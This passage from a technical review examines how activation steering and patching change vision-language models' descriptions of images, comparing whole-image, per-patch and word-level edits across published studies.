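The wording of the prompt can change which positions decide the answer. Listing the possible answers shifted object naming towards the text route, but paraphrasing the question did not. This may explain why Bhutani and colleagues, who used multiple-choice questions, found that image tokens lose their influence early. When they copied in all the clean image tokens, the share of answers recovered fell below half at about layer 10 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5 and layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2-VL. Across seven models, this happened 31 to 55% of the way through the language model. With open questions, the swaps by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues still had most of their effect at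 layer 12 of LLaVA-1.5 and layer 18 of Qwen2-VL, and the strip swaps by Cui and colleagues worked until about layer 24. For counting, *Getting to the Point* (2026) reports that swapping image tokens changed the count in earlier layers but not in the last ones.

Around the limit, Bhutani and colleagues found a short range of layers, averaging 1.3 to 4.4 layers, in which either the image tokens or the text tokens alone were enough to give the right answer. Editing only the image tokens in this range may therefore fail. The same overlap may explain Qwen2-VL 7B's lower score in the banana experiment. In about a quarter of the pairs, swapping all positions produced the usual colour, but swapping only the image tokens or only the text tokens did not.

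Swapping activations can give an estimate of the limit before any steering. Bhutani and colleagues ran a model on a clean picture and replaced its image tokens, one layer at a time, with those of a plain grey picture. They found the first layer at which half of the answers that depended on the image survived the swap, then added the typical gap between this layer and the limit in the other models. This estimate was off by 1.5 layers on average, compared with 3.7 when they assumed that the limit comes at the same relative depth in every model. Linear probes and the logit lens can't replace this test, because both could still read information from image tokens after the model had stopped using it.

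### Single patches in the vision encoder

In *Where To Look?*, S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) report results that seem to conflict with the evidence that an object's own patches matter most. They added noise to a picture, restored one token at one layer of the vision encoder, and measured how much of the match between the picture and a description, such as "the lady with the blue shirt", came back. Then they compared each token's effect with its overlap with a box around the object. Across 100 pictures in CLIP, the correlation was only 0.062. In six larger models it ranged from −0.02 to 0.09.

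Some of this may be due to how they measured overlap, which was the area shared by the patch and the box divided by the total area the two cover. A patch that lies entirely inside a box of 48 patches scores only 1/48, or 0.02, while a patch that fills a tiny box scores close to 1. If the correlation combines pictures with objects of different sizes, it will be weak even when every influential patch lies on its object. The paper's example of a mismatch is a token that restored 72% of the match but had an overlap of only 0.049, the score a patch would get if it were wholly inside a box of about 20 patches. Other influential tokens in the study had no overlap, so the measure doesn't explain everything.

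Restoring one token at a time is also a poor test of a region whose patches carry redundant information. A single clean patch among dozens of noisy ones may have little effect, even if the whole group decides the answer. Neo et al. and Schaumlöffel et al. removed the object's tokens together. *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) takes an approach between single-token restoration and removing the whole object. It sorts image tokens into those before, inside and after the object's region and measures each group's effect separately.

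The CLIP experiment also measures a different output, a match score computed from the class token, which LLaVA-1.5 discards. A background patch can influence that token early in the encoder without holding the object's identity when the patches reach the language model. The removal experiments intervened after the encoder had finished mixing information across the patches.

S and colleagues describe their evidence from the larger models as preliminary, and some of their measurements vary widely between runs. For one type of image damage, the strongest effect of any token in their Qwen model averaged 0.54, with a standard deviation of 0.38. The study is weak evidence against steering an object's patches as a group in the language model, but stronger evidence against picking a single patch in the encoder just because it shows part of the object.

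## Steering experiments that change every image token

The simplest way to steer a model's description of an image is to add one vector to all of the image's tokens. In theory, this should be easy to get working but hard to confine to one object. For an edit of the sofa photograph to count as targeted, the model must describe a dog on the sofa, still identify the second cat as a cat, and leave the rest of the description unchanged. Researchers have rarely tested whether other objects stay the same.

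### Changing one object class into another

Rajaram and colleagues steered LLaVA-NeXT between random pairs of ImageNet classes. They showed the model a picture of one class, added the vector towards the other class at every image position in one layer, and asked nine questions. Some were open, such as what the picture shows or how large its main subject usually is. In others, they named a class and asked whether the picture was related to it. They give the number of pairs as 50 in the main text but 200 in an appendix.

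A language model rated the answers. To check its ratings, people chose the more grammatical of two answers and picked which of four classes best fitted an answer. Both kinds of choice correlated strongly with the ratings. The vectors therefore pass the first test, since they move answers towards the new class.

The example answers show what happened to the rest of the picture. When the researchers steered hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic. The outdoor setting survived, but the vector brought in more than a pizza. Four other examples show the effect of increasing the strength:

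| Picture | Target class | Moderate strength | High strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken on fallen leaves | Pizza | Roast chicken on dried leaves or herbs | Pizza on a wooden surface |
| Two lions | Backpack | Two people in lion costumes | Two people wearing backpacks |
| Pot on a stove | Groom | Hands holding a pot on a stove | Man in formal clothes at a podium |
| Basketball player | Lemon | Person in a yellow top holding a yellow fruit | Person in a yellow top |

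Some facts about the original picture persist, such as the number of lions. But at high strength, the kitchen and the basketball court disappear, and the "lemon" vector produces yellow clothing and no lemon. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens. They do suggest that the averaged vectors also pick up associated content, because photographs of backpacks often include people and photographs of grooms often show formal events.

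The ratings don't penalize this kind of damage, and most ImageNet pictures have one main subject, which leaves no second object to check.

In another example, the researchers switched on a single water-related SAE feature at every image token of a picture of a cannon on dry land. The model still described the cannon, but it added water in one plausible place, a moat, even though the feature was equally active across the whole image. An edit to the whole image can thus produce a local change in the answer, but the experimenter doesn't choose where that change appears.

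Steering worked better in earlier layers. To find out why, Rajaram and colleagues set all image tokens to zero at one layer at a time. Doing this early ruined the answers, but after layer 12 of 32 it made almost no difference. They conclude that the image information has moved to the text tokens by then. However, they scored the answers only for coherence, so the result shows that the model can write sensible sentences without its image tokens in these later layers, but not that it can still describe the picture correctly.

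### Vectors taken from text

Rajaram and colleagues also tried to steer the image tokens with vectors from words. One version used the difference between the output-layer vectors of two class names, and the other used the difference between the activations that the names produced inside the language model. Neither did better than random vectors.

Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, had more success. They took vectors from the text-only models underlying three vision-language models. For each kind of concept, they wrote 20 sentences and marked one word in each, such as "on" in a sentence about a cat on a table. Their mean-shift vector is

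v = mean activation of the marked words − mean activation of the other words in the same sentences

They added v to the prompt's text tokens, image tokens or both, but never to the words of the answer. For each choice, they searched for the best layer and strength on 500 to 600 questions from CV-Bench, a test of visual understanding. The table gives the accuracy on 150 other questions per task, with changes in percentage points.

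| Model | Task | No steering | Text tokens | Image tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | Spatial relations | 76.0% | +7.3 | +2.7 | +5.3 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | Counting | 59.3% | +0.7 | +2.7 | +2.7 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | Spatial relations | 79.3% | +4.0 | −0.7 | +4.0 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | Counting | 63.3% | +0.7 | +1.3 | 0.0 |
| Idefics3-8B | Spatial relations | 73.3% | +6.7 | +3.3 | +7.3 |
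| Idefics3-8B | Counting | 59.3% | +0.7 | +1.3 | +1.3 |

For spatial relations, steering text tokens worked better than steering image tokens in all three models. This fits the finding that Qwen3-VL moves information about relations into the words of the question. For counting, steering image tokens worked slightly better in all three.

The test sets are small, however. One question is worth 0.67 points, so the advantage of text tokens for relations in PaliGemma2-3B comes to seven questions. The advantage of image tokens for counting is three questions in that model and one in each of the others. Gan and colleagues tested some of their results for statistical significance, but only on two other datasets. The advantage of text tokens for relations is plausible because it appears in three models with sizeable gaps, but the advantage of image tokens for counting could easily be chance.

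The comparison may also be biased against image tokens. The steering vectors have the scale of text activations, but image-token activations usually have larger norms, so the same vector changes their direction less. The highest strength tested was 1.0, and it worked best in one search on PaliGemma2-3B, which suggests that an even higher value might have worked better. PaliGemma2 also lets image tokens attend to the question, so an edit to its text tokens can spread to the image. However, steering text tokens still worked better for relations in Idefics3, which uses a causal mask.

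It is also unclear what the vectors changed. The relation vector represents words like "on" and "under" in general and doesn't indicate whether a cup is to the left or right of a bowl. A vector for attributes, made from words like "red" and "beautiful", also improved answers about relations, so part of the gain may come from a general effect, such as closer attention to the picture. A comparison with random vectors would help settle this, but Gan and colleagues don't report one. When Cui and colleagues amplified spatial signals across the whole image, even random directions corrected some errors.

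The largest gain came on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes, where the counting vector raised Idefics3's score from 59.8% to 94.0%. That gain is too large to be chance, but it may not reflect better counting. Without steering, the model scored 66.5% on a harder version of the test, so something other than poor counting, such as a problem with answer format, may have lowered its 59.8% score.

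One demonstration conflicts with the failure in LLaVA-NeXT. Gan and colleagues showed PaliGemma2-10B a plain yellow-orange picture and added a "red" feature from a text-only SAE to all image tokens at layer 20. The most likely answer changed to orange at a strength of about 50 and to red above 75. In a blog post, the team interprets the intermediate orange as a change in how the model sees the picture. But a vector that only made reddish colour words more likely could produce the same sequence. The picture was also a single colour, so it contained nothing else for the edit to disturb.

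The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | Rajaram and colleagues | Gan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | LLaVA-NeXT | PaliGemma2 and Idefics3 |
| Vector | Difference between two class names | Marked words minus other words, or SAE and classifier directions |
| Task | Replace the class in the picture | Improve answers about relations and counts, or change a colour |
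| Tokens steered | Image | Text, image or both |
| Measure | Ratings of free-form answers | Accuracy on short questions, or probabilities of colour words |

The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. For relations, most of the gain came from steering text tokens, where one would expect a vector from text to work. At image tokens, the mean-shift vectors changed accuracy by −0.7 to +3.3 points across both tasks. Replacing a lion with a backpack probably requires a vector to have the same meaning in image tokens as in text, but a gain of that size doesn't.

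Rajaram and colleagues say their own attempt failed because image tokens in LLaVA-NeXT share more features with text in later layers, but by then the model no longer relies on those tokens. The colour demonstration suggests that this obstacle doesn't apply to every model or concept. Using vectors from class names to try to replace objects in PaliGemma2 would show whether the difference comes from the model or the task.

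### Making a model rely on the picture

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* tested steering on the same recoloured objects it used for its activation swaps. The goal was to make models report the colour in the picture, such as "blue" for a blue banana, when they would otherwise report the object's usual colour.

For linear steering, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens and 200 training examples, then subtracted the average for the normal pictures from the average for the recoloured ones. They added the resulting vector at every token position, including those of the answer as the model generated it. Because the examples covered many objects and colours, the particular colours should largely cancel out, leaving a vector that may be closer to "this object has an unusual colour" than to "blue".

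For SAE steering, they averaged the activations of the current input and rewrote the average as SAE features. They then strengthened 50 features that were more active for recoloured pictures and weakened 50 that were more active for normal ones. They added the resulting change at every position. The table gives the results on 293 other images.

| Model | Correct without steering | Linear: gain in points | Linear: improved / spoiled | SAE: gain in points | SAE: improved / spoiled |
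|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 86.0% | +1.4 | 6 / 2 | +2.0 | 6 / 0 |
| InternVL2 8B | 83.6% | +3.4 | 16 / 6 | +3.8 | 14 / 3 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 88.4% | +3.4 | 11 / 1 | +2.0 | 8 / 2 |

The net gains are between 4 and 11 images. If the answers that steering changed were equally likely to become right or wrong, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would occur less than 1% of the time, but one at least as uneven as 6 to 2 would occur almost 30% of the time. Even the stronger results look better than they are, because the table shows the best of five layers for each method, apparently chosen on the same 293 images.

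Nooralahzadeh and colleagues say that SAE steering is more precise in early layers. Across the three models, SAE steering improved 28 answers and spoiled 5, while linear steering improved 33 and spoiled 9. These numbers are too small to rank the methods.

As a control, the researchers steered only the last token, which had no effect. They see this as further evidence that visual information is spread over many tokens. But they had averaged the vector over all positions, most of which hold image tokens, so there was little reason to expect it to work on the last token. They don't report results for random vectors or for steering the image tokens alone, so the trials don't show which steered positions mattered.

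They also report no test on pictures in the usual colours, which matters because a vector that represents "unusual colour" could make a model call a yellow banana blue.

Steering again worked best in early layers. In InternVL2, linear steering gained 3.4 points at layer 3, 2.4 at layers 6 and 13, nothing at layer 19 and 0.3 at layer 26. Yet in the earlier experiment, swapping only the image tokens at layer 19 changed 51% of the answers. The image tokens could evidently still affect the answer at that depth, but one averaged vector was too crude to improve the results.

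Results from LLaVA-1.5 also suggest that image tokens matter beyond the early layers. Shi, Yang and Liu (2026), in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, trained a vector on a single example, using a better and a worse caption written by the model. They added it to all image tokens at one layer to stop the model from describing objects that weren't there. At high strength, the vector reduced these hallucinations when added at layers 1 to 5, increased them at layers 10 to 22 and had little effect after layer 25. If the model had stopped using its image tokens by layer 12, strong edits to them in later layers should have had no effect.

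With the best settings, the share of captions that contained a hallucinated object fell from 53.0% to 28.8%. The share of real objects that the captions mentioned also fell, from 81.0% to 77.3%. This second measure helps show whether steering harmed the rest of the caption, and it depends on the training example. For these results, Shi and colleagues picked an example on which the model's captions varied widely in quality. With randomly chosen examples, the share of real objects mentioned averaged only 67.4%.

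The same method also raised LLaVA-1.5's score on questions about position from 128.3 to 160.0 out of 200. Since the vector is identical at every patch, the model must have made better use of position information it already had, perhaps by attending more to the image.

### Words that depend on the image

Averaging can weaken a visual signal over the words of an answer as well as over patches. In *Steer Where It Matters*, Zhang, Li and colleagues measured how much each word depended on the image. They had a model write an answer about a picture, then computed the probability of each word with and without the picture, keeping the earlier words the same:

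Δ_t = log p(word t | image, question, earlier words) − log p(word t | question, earlier words)

The difference was close to zero for most words, and a small share of the words accounted for much of the total. For the 5% of words with the largest differences, the image changed the word's probability by a factor of at least 10 in LLaVA-1.5 and at least 20 in Qwen2.5-VL.

The effect of the image is clearly uneven, but in LLaVA-1.5 it may not be as sparse as the paper suggests. The 5% of words that depended least on the image had differences of up to 0.435, which would mean the image changed the probability of nearly all words by a factor of more than 1.5.

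Averaging over all the words dilutes the vector if only a fraction q of them depends on the image. Scaling the vector back to its proper length also scales up the noise, so the mean squared error is about 1/q times what it would be if the average covered only the relevant words. The experiment measured only words, so it doesn't show how many patches carry the signal.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the dilution by building the vector from a comparison of the words that depend most on the image with those that depend least. They then refine it on answers that people have corrected. During generation, they steer each word more strongly when the image changes the model's prediction more. The table separates the effects of these steps on AMBER, a test of hallucination in image descriptions.

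| Steering | LLaVA-1.5: answers with hallucinations | LLaVA-1.5: real objects covered | Qwen2.5-VL: answers with hallucinations | Qwen2.5-VL: real objects covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 50.3% | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| First vector, fixed strength | 35.9% | 45.4% | 26.8% | 50.8% |
| Refined vector, fixed strength | 28.1% | 44.5% | 20.0% | 48.9% |
| Refined vector, strength set for each word | 19.7% | 51.8% | 16.7% | 51.2% |

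With a fixed strength, the models hallucinated less but also left out more of what was in the picture. Setting the strength separately for each word reduced hallucinations further and brought coverage back to nearly its original level or above it. The last two rows use the same vector, so the difference between them comes from how the steering was distributed over the answer, although the total amount of steering may also have differed. Setting the strength this way requires running the model a second time without the image for every word, which roughly doubles the time to write an answer.

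In LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, much of the collateral damage came from applying steering to words that didn't need it. Unnecessarily steering image patches may do similar damage, but testing this would require varying the steering strength across the image.

### The missing test

Apart from the class vectors and the colour demonstration, these experiments tried to change a model's general behaviour, for example by making it hallucinate less or rely more on the picture. Such a change should affect every object, so the test with the second cat doesn't apply in the same way. The closest equivalent is to check that steering doesn't change answers that were already right.

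| Experiment | Intended change | Other objects unchanged | Rest of the answer intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class vectors in LLaVA-NeXT | Yes | Not tested | Rated only for coherence; some examples lose the setting |
| Text-derived vectors, relations and counting | Mostly small gains | Not tested | Not tested, since answers were a letter or a number |
| Recoloured objects | Small gains | Not tested | Not tested, but spoiled answers counted |
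| One vector against hallucination | Yes | Not tested | Slightly fewer real objects mentioned |
| Strength set for each word | Yes | Not tested | Coverage of real objects about the same or better |

The gap matters most for the class vectors, since they are the closest match to turning a cat into a dog. Testing them on photographs with two objects, as Du and colleagues did for colours, would show how far the change spreads. The existing results show that steering the whole image can change an answer and often changes too much, but not how much of the excess comes from steering every patch. Measuring that would require applying the same vector to the object's patches alone.

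### Edits that depend on each patch

An edit can cover every image token without being the same everywhere. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, replace one concept with another in proportion to how much of the first concept each token contains:

h_i ← h_i − (h_i · v_A) v_A + (h_i · v_A) v_B

Here v_A and v_B are unit vectors for the old and new concepts, such as red and blue. The product h_i · v_A measures how much "red" there is at position i, and the edit moves that amount to "blue". A patch of white wall should therefore change much less than a patch of red petal, whereas adding a constant vector would shift both by the same amount. The method also has no steering strength to tune, because the size of each edit scales with the length of the image token's vector.

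Savietto and colleagues computed the directions from synthetic pictures of a single coloured shape in many positions, which avoids most of the background differences that affect collections of photographs. The directions still worked on real pictures. After the edit from red to blue, Qwen2.5-VL described a red rose as blue, in fluent text that stayed on topic.

The researchers then tested the method in three models on 60 photographs, ten for each of six colours. Directions from averaged activations worked better than directions from trained classifiers, which may separate the training pictures by features the model doesn't use. For each photograph, they asked only what colour the object was, so the test couldn't show whether the edit also changed other things of the same colour.

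The formula suggests that the patches of a red vase beside the rose would turn blue as well. The same edit with directions for "cat" and "dog" could leave the sofa unchanged, but it would change both the cat on the sofa and the cat on the rug.

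## Steering experiments that change selected patches or words

Kravets and colleagues tried almost the same edit as the one wanted for the sofa photograph. Their model described a picture as a cat sitting on a couch with a pillow. After they added a "dog" direction at the cat's patches only, it described a dog sitting on a couch with a pillow. With a different vision encoder, the same kind of edit usually changed nothing, although the language model received the same number of image tokens.

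### Replacing an object at its own patches

Vectors taken from class names had failed to replace objects in LLaVA-NeXT. Kravets and colleagues trained their model so that directions from text would work on image tokens. They froze the vision encoder and the language model and trained only the projector, a single matrix, to minimize

L = L_CE + (1/|M|) Σ_{l∈M} ‖SAE_l(e_l) − e_l‖²

The first term penalizes wrong words in the model's answers. The second penalizes whatever an SAE trained only on text can't reconstruct, which pushes the image tokens towards sums of features that already have labels, such as "dog". Here e_l stands for the image-token activations at layer l, and M is the first five layers of the language model. With the second term, image tokens fitted the text SAEs from the first layer, whereas without it, those in two Gemma-2 models fitted only in the last layers and those in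 LLaMA-3.1-8B never did.

The steering test used 100 COCO photographs in which the target object covered 2 to 30% of the picture, or roughly 5 to 77 of the 256 patches. The team steered only the patches inside the object's labelled box, in the first three layers of Gemma or the first two of LLaMA. The strength was 10 both for subtracting an object's direction and for adding another's. A language model then compared the new description with the old one and with the picture. The table gives results out of 100 for Gemma-2-2B and for two earlier methods, VisionSAE and PatchSAE, which steer inside CLIP. An edit counts as "clean" if it succeeded without adding details absent from the picture.

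| Method and encoder | Patches steered | Removed: clean | Removed: invented details | Replaced: clean | Replaced: invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-trained projector, DINOv2 | Object | 47 | 49 | 59 | 28 |
| SAE-trained projector, I-JEPA | Object | 8 | 25 | 17 | 47 |
| SAE-trained projector, CLIP | Object | 18 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Ordinary projector, DINOv2 | Object | 10 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Ordinary projector, I-JEPA | Object | 8 | 18 | 20 | 9 |
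| Ordinary projector, CLIP | Object | 13 | 20 | 16 | 6 |
| PatchSAE, CLIP | Object | 5 | 55 | 34 | 31 |
| VisionSAE, CLIP | Object | 24 | 23 | 23 | 14 |
| VisionSAE, CLIP | All | 11 | 84 | 8 | 49 |

With DINOv2 and the SAE-trained projector, the edit replaced the object in 87 pictures and removed it in 96. It scored 47% higher than the best earlier method for replacement and 35% higher for removal, with clean edits counted double. Larger language models gave similar results. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, 93 replacements succeeded, 63 of them cleanly.

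About half of the successful removals came with invented details. When the team removed the cat from the couch, the model reported a person in a white shirt and a red scarf. Subtracting "cat" removes the animal's identity from the patches but doesn't reveal the couch behind it. The patches still show that something is there, so the language model invents what it is. Replacement avoids this problem by giving those patches new content.

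The two VisionSAE rows show the same method applied to every patch and to only the object's patches, a comparison the whole-image experiments lacked. Steering every patch removed the object in 95 pictures but added invented details in 84 of them. Steering only the object's patches removed it in 47, but clean removals rose from 11 to 24 and clean replacements from 8 to 23. Much of the damage therefore came from steering patches outside the object. Steering only the object's patches also failed more often, which fits the attention arithmetic if the strength per patch stayed the same.

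The scoring could misjudge the sofa photograph in two ways. A replacement counted as a failure if the old object still appeared in the description, so a model that correctly reported a dog on the sofa and a second cat on the rug would have scored zero. The judge also checked for added details but not for missing ones, so "a dog" alone could have counted as a clean success. Kravets and colleagues also do not report steering an equally large area elsewhere in the picture.

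They used the couch picture to check whether the vector simply made the model more likely to write "dog". When they applied "minus cat, plus dog" to the prompt's text tokens, the model described a dog playing in the grass with a cat next to it. Without any picture, the steered model described a dog running in a park. Only the edit at the patches kept the couch and the pillow. This is one example, but it shows the difference between changing what the model takes the picture to contain and changing which words it favours.

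### How much depends on the vision encoder

Kravets and colleagues tested whether SAE features appear in the right place. They took the three most active features at each layer for 380 COCO photographs and kept those whose labels named an object in the picture. They then checked whether each feature's most active token fell inside that object's bounding box. The table gives the share of features for which it did.

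| Encoder | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.927 | 0.918 | 0.913 |
| I-JEPA | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.770 |
| CLIP | 0.201 | 0.642 | 0.261 |

Kravets and colleagues attribute the differences to how each encoder was trained. CLIP learned to match whole images with whole captions, which does little to keep an object's information at the object's own patches. I-JEPA learned to predict the representations of hidden parts of an image from the visible parts, which favours features that neighbouring patches share. DINOv2 learned from images alone, with an objective that relates local views of a picture to the whole, and they argue that this makes each patch represent its own content. The explanation is plausible, but no experiment varied the objective alone. The encoders also differ in training data, and I-JEPA differs in size.

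The steering examples show what the low CLIP score could mean in practice. Editing the patches of a cat on a striped curtain did not change a word of CLIP's description, whether the edit was meant to remove the cat or turn it into a dog. Edits to a bird on a branch and a motorcycle at night also had no effect. Steering every token to change a cat on a sofa into a dog produced a description of a person in a blue jacket standing by a fence.

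All three encoders produced 256 patch tokens, so the number of tokens can't explain why local replacement succeeded 87 times with DINOv2 and 11 times with CLIP. A better explanation is that the encoder moves information between locations, but that can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP's localization score rose from 0.201 to 0.642 with a larger Gemma model. The encoder was frozen and the projector handles each patch separately, so CLIP's output must have contained enough information about location to support the higher score. With the smaller model, part of the problem was how the projector and the language model used that output.

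The score may also understate how much information CLIP keeps in its original location. It uses only the token where a feature is strongest, and in CLIP the strongest activations fell on about five different tokens per image, compared with eight or nine for the other encoders. A few unusual background tokens, like the high-norm ones, could therefore dominate the result. In the removal experiments on LLaVA-1.5, which also uses CLIP, most of an object's identity was in or next to its own patches. The score of 0.201 is also harder to interpret without a chance level. If the boxes cover about a fifth of the image on average, a randomly chosen token would do equally well.

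The steering results also suggest that the vector's direction matters. DINOv2 allowed only 3 replacements with an ordinary projector but 87 after SAE training. PatchSAE replaced 65 objects by editing their patches inside CLIP, far more than the SAE-trained projector did with CLIP. Local control thus requires both an encoder that keeps objects roughly in place and a vector that has the intended meaning at those tokens. Kravets and colleagues used the same coefficient for every edit, so some failures may also have come from edits that were too weak for a particular encoder's tokens.

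The number of tokens does not seem to be the main obstacle, because edits can have little effect even when each object has only one token. Son, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this with satellite and aerial images in *When Do Frozen VLMs Respond to Image-Free Object-Token Edits?* They averaged an encoder's features over each object, added its position, and gave the language model only these object tokens. Then they deleted one, such as the token for the only ship in part of a harbour, and asked the model whether a ship was there. In crowded scenes, this lowered the probability of "yes" by only 0.002 to 0.003 more than deleting an irrelevant token did.

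Training the projector on examples of such edits raised that difference to between 0.04 and 0.05 in crowded scenes and to 0.51 in sparse ones, where a detector and a segmentation model outlined the objects. So having one position per object wasn't enough by itself to make the model respond to edits. Spreading an object over several positions still seems to matter once a model has learned to respond. On small crowded tiles, the difference after edit training was 0.408 with one outline per detected object but 0.002 when a segmentation model supplied every region it found, often splitting objects into pieces. Son and colleagues suspect that the number of tokens explains only part of that gap.

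### Choosing which object a question is about

An experimenter can also leave an object's identity alone and change whether the model treats it as the object in question. Song and colleagues had shown that, when the question comes before the image, a classifier can read from an object's tokens whether the question concerns it. Song and colleagues turned this signal into a steering vector. They ran Qwen 2.5 VL on the same picture with two prompts, such as "How many shapes are red?" and "How many shapes are blue?", and computed

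v = mean of [h(object, when the prompt refers to it) − h(object, when it does not)]

over the tokens of objects in many pictures of coloured shapes. The two runs share every pixel, so differences in background cancel completely. But under a causal mask the method works only with the prompt first, since otherwise the vector is zero.

The researchers then added v to one object's tokens or subtracted it from them. If a picture has one green shape and the question asks how many there are, subtracting v from that shape's tokens should change the answer from 1 to 0, while adding v to the tokens of a blue cross should change it to 2. For a question about the object to the left of a landmark, they subtracted v from that object's tokens and added it to those of the object on the right, so that the model would name the wrong one.

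Song and colleagues tested each task on 1,000 pictures that the model had originally answered correctly. The edits succeeded about 60% of the time for counting and nearly always for yes-or-no and spatial questions. Random vectors of the same length did consistently worse. A strong random edit can turn a 1 into a 0 or a "yes" into a "no" by destroying the object's representation, so they used only edit strengths below the point where random vectors began to work.

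The counting task also tested whether the edit was selective. Each picture had three objects, so if adding v to the blue cross had also marked the third object, the model could have answered 3. The edit counted as a success only if the answer was 2. In the spatial task, the model had to name the other object, so the edit had to leave that object's colour and shape readable. Vectors from the coloured shapes also worked on 100 COCO photographs, but Song and colleagues chose photographs without two objects of the same class, so they didn't test whether the vectors could distinguish between such objects, such as two cats.

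These experiments are strong evidence that an edit at one object's patches can control how a model treats that object, although each edit covered a block of 15 of the model's 28 layers. Counting was less reliable, and the vector from the spatial task didn't transfer well to it, which suggests that models use other signals for counting.

Putting the prompt before the image may also keep image tokens influential into later layers. When Song and colleagues froze the tokens of the object in question from a chosen layer onward, the model became less confident in the right answer, even when they froze them only in the last layers. When the image comes first, image tokens often lose their influence around the middle of the network. The best layers for steering therefore depend on whether the prompt or the image comes first, as well as on the model.

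### Steering at the words of a question

Information about spatial relations often moves from the image tokens to the question's words, so researchers can intervene on those words and change far fewer tokens. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues placed computer-generated objects at different points of a four-by-four grid on varied backgrounds. They recorded the activation at the word naming each object, subtracted that object's average over all grid positions, and averaged the remainder over objects for each position. This left one direction per position, largely independent of the object.

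To reverse a model's belief about an object, they edited the word's activation:

h ← h + Δ(new location) − Δ(mirrored location)

Each Δ was five times as long as the word's own activation. Across 11 models, the edit changed which of two opposite answers, such as "left" and "right", was more likely in a median of 64.6% of cases. Noise vectors of the same length did so in 29.5%. An edit this large probably overwrites much of the original activation, which may be why even noise reversed so many answers. The 35-point gap between the edit and noise is therefore more meaningful than the 64.6% alone.

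Steering worked best in the middle layers, where information passes from image to text. In LLaVA, steering an object's position left or right didn't change the model's answers about above and below. But steering it up or down in LLaVA-1.5 also changed answers about front and behind, so vertical steering was less targeted.

The control at other words gave less clear results. In Qwen's 3-billion-parameter model, adding the location directions at the object's word reversed 81% of beliefs, and adding them at the words "left" and "right" reversed 48%. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, the figures were 48% and 15%. The later *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, by Wang and Xu, found almost no effect when either the direction or the word was incorrect. Wang and Xu subtract the effect of a random vector of the same length. The earlier percentages appear not to include this correction, which may explain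 much of the difference.

Wang and Xu asked ten models which quarter of a picture an object was in, then measured how much more often steering moved the answer to a chosen quarter than a random vector did. At the best layer, the difference ranged from 8 to 33 percentage points across the models. Steering at early layers had almost no effect, even though the word already carried a usable location direction there. The best layer for colour was earlier than the best layer for location in nine of the ten models, so experimenters can't assume that one layer suits every concept.

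The prompt mattered as much as the layer. The gain at the object's word was positive in all ten models when they were prompted to describe where they saw the object, but fell to 0.6 points or less in eight when they were prompted to think step by step. These figures cover only the first word of the answer, which can miss an effect that appears later. In three models that still answered reasonably well when thinking step by step, steering towards the wrong quarter lowered the accuracy of the full answer by 13 to 16 points. The first word can also exaggerate an effect, as in Janus-Pro, which had the largest first-word gain but lost no accuracy in full answers.

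Steering a model at the words is an efficient way to change where it locates an object, but a poor way to change what the object is, such as turning the cat on the sofa into a dog. The question "What does this picture show?" has no word for the cat, and a question that mentions a cat might not distinguish between two of them. When Qwen3-VL 4B named an object, its answer also normally followed the image tokens rather than the words.

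### Selecting tokens to build the vector

Choosing tokens by their effect on the answer would avoid having to outline an object. *GRAINS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses integrated gradients to score how much each image and text token favours a preferred answer over a worse one. In vision-language models, it selects the 20 tokens that most favour each answer, masks each group in turn, and records how the activation at the final token changes. The main direction of change across 50 examples gives one vector per group, and the steering vector is the difference between the two.

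The method uses the selected tokens only to compute the steering vector v. It then adds v at every position in each layer and rescales each activation to its original length. The experiments therefore test which tokens are useful for computing v, but not which tokens should receive it.

On MMHal-Bench, a test of hallucination, the method lowered LLaVA-1.6-7B's hallucination rate from 62.4% to 51.4%. On SPA-VL, a safety test, the share of cases in which the model assigned the preferred answer a higher probability rose from 40.2% to 48.4%. Selecting only image tokens gave 46.5% and selecting only text tokens gave 44.3%, so both kinds contributed. Nguyen and colleagues compared selected tokens with random ones only in a text model, Llama-3.1-8B, so their results don't show whether selected image tokens work better than random ones. In Llama, average accuracy over three tests was 50.1% without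 steering, 52.8% with random tokens and 59.8% with selected tokens.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 58.6% on MMMU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning with images. Its score fell to 58.1% with GrAInS and to 41.5% with a version of Panickssery and colleagues' contrastive vectors. GrAInS steers every position, so its small drop shows that steering everywhere doesn't have to do much harm to a model's general abilities. The direction and the rescaling also matter. However, MMMU doesn't test whether an edit stays within one object, and GrAInS was built to change general behaviour.

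### Controlling whether the model relies on the picture

A vector at a single position can also determine whether a model answers from the image or from memory. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 3,049 pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as the Eiffel Tower surrounded by desert. For each picture, they asked the model to answer once from the image and once while ignoring it. The model passed only if it favoured the right answer both times.

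They used activation patching at the last token to find the layers where this choice takes effect, in the middle to upper part of all six models they studied. There they learned a direction u of length 1 and set the activation's component along it to a fixed value c:

h ← h − (h · u)u + cu

One value of c makes the model follow the image and another makes it follow its prior knowledge. This edit sets the component to the same value whatever it was before, unlike adding αv. The average share of pictures passed was 14.7% with written instructions, 37.7% with the vector and no instructions, 5.9% with a random direction, and 52.7% with finetuning. The researchers learned u in the finetuned models and applied it to the original ones, so the original models could respond to it without further training.

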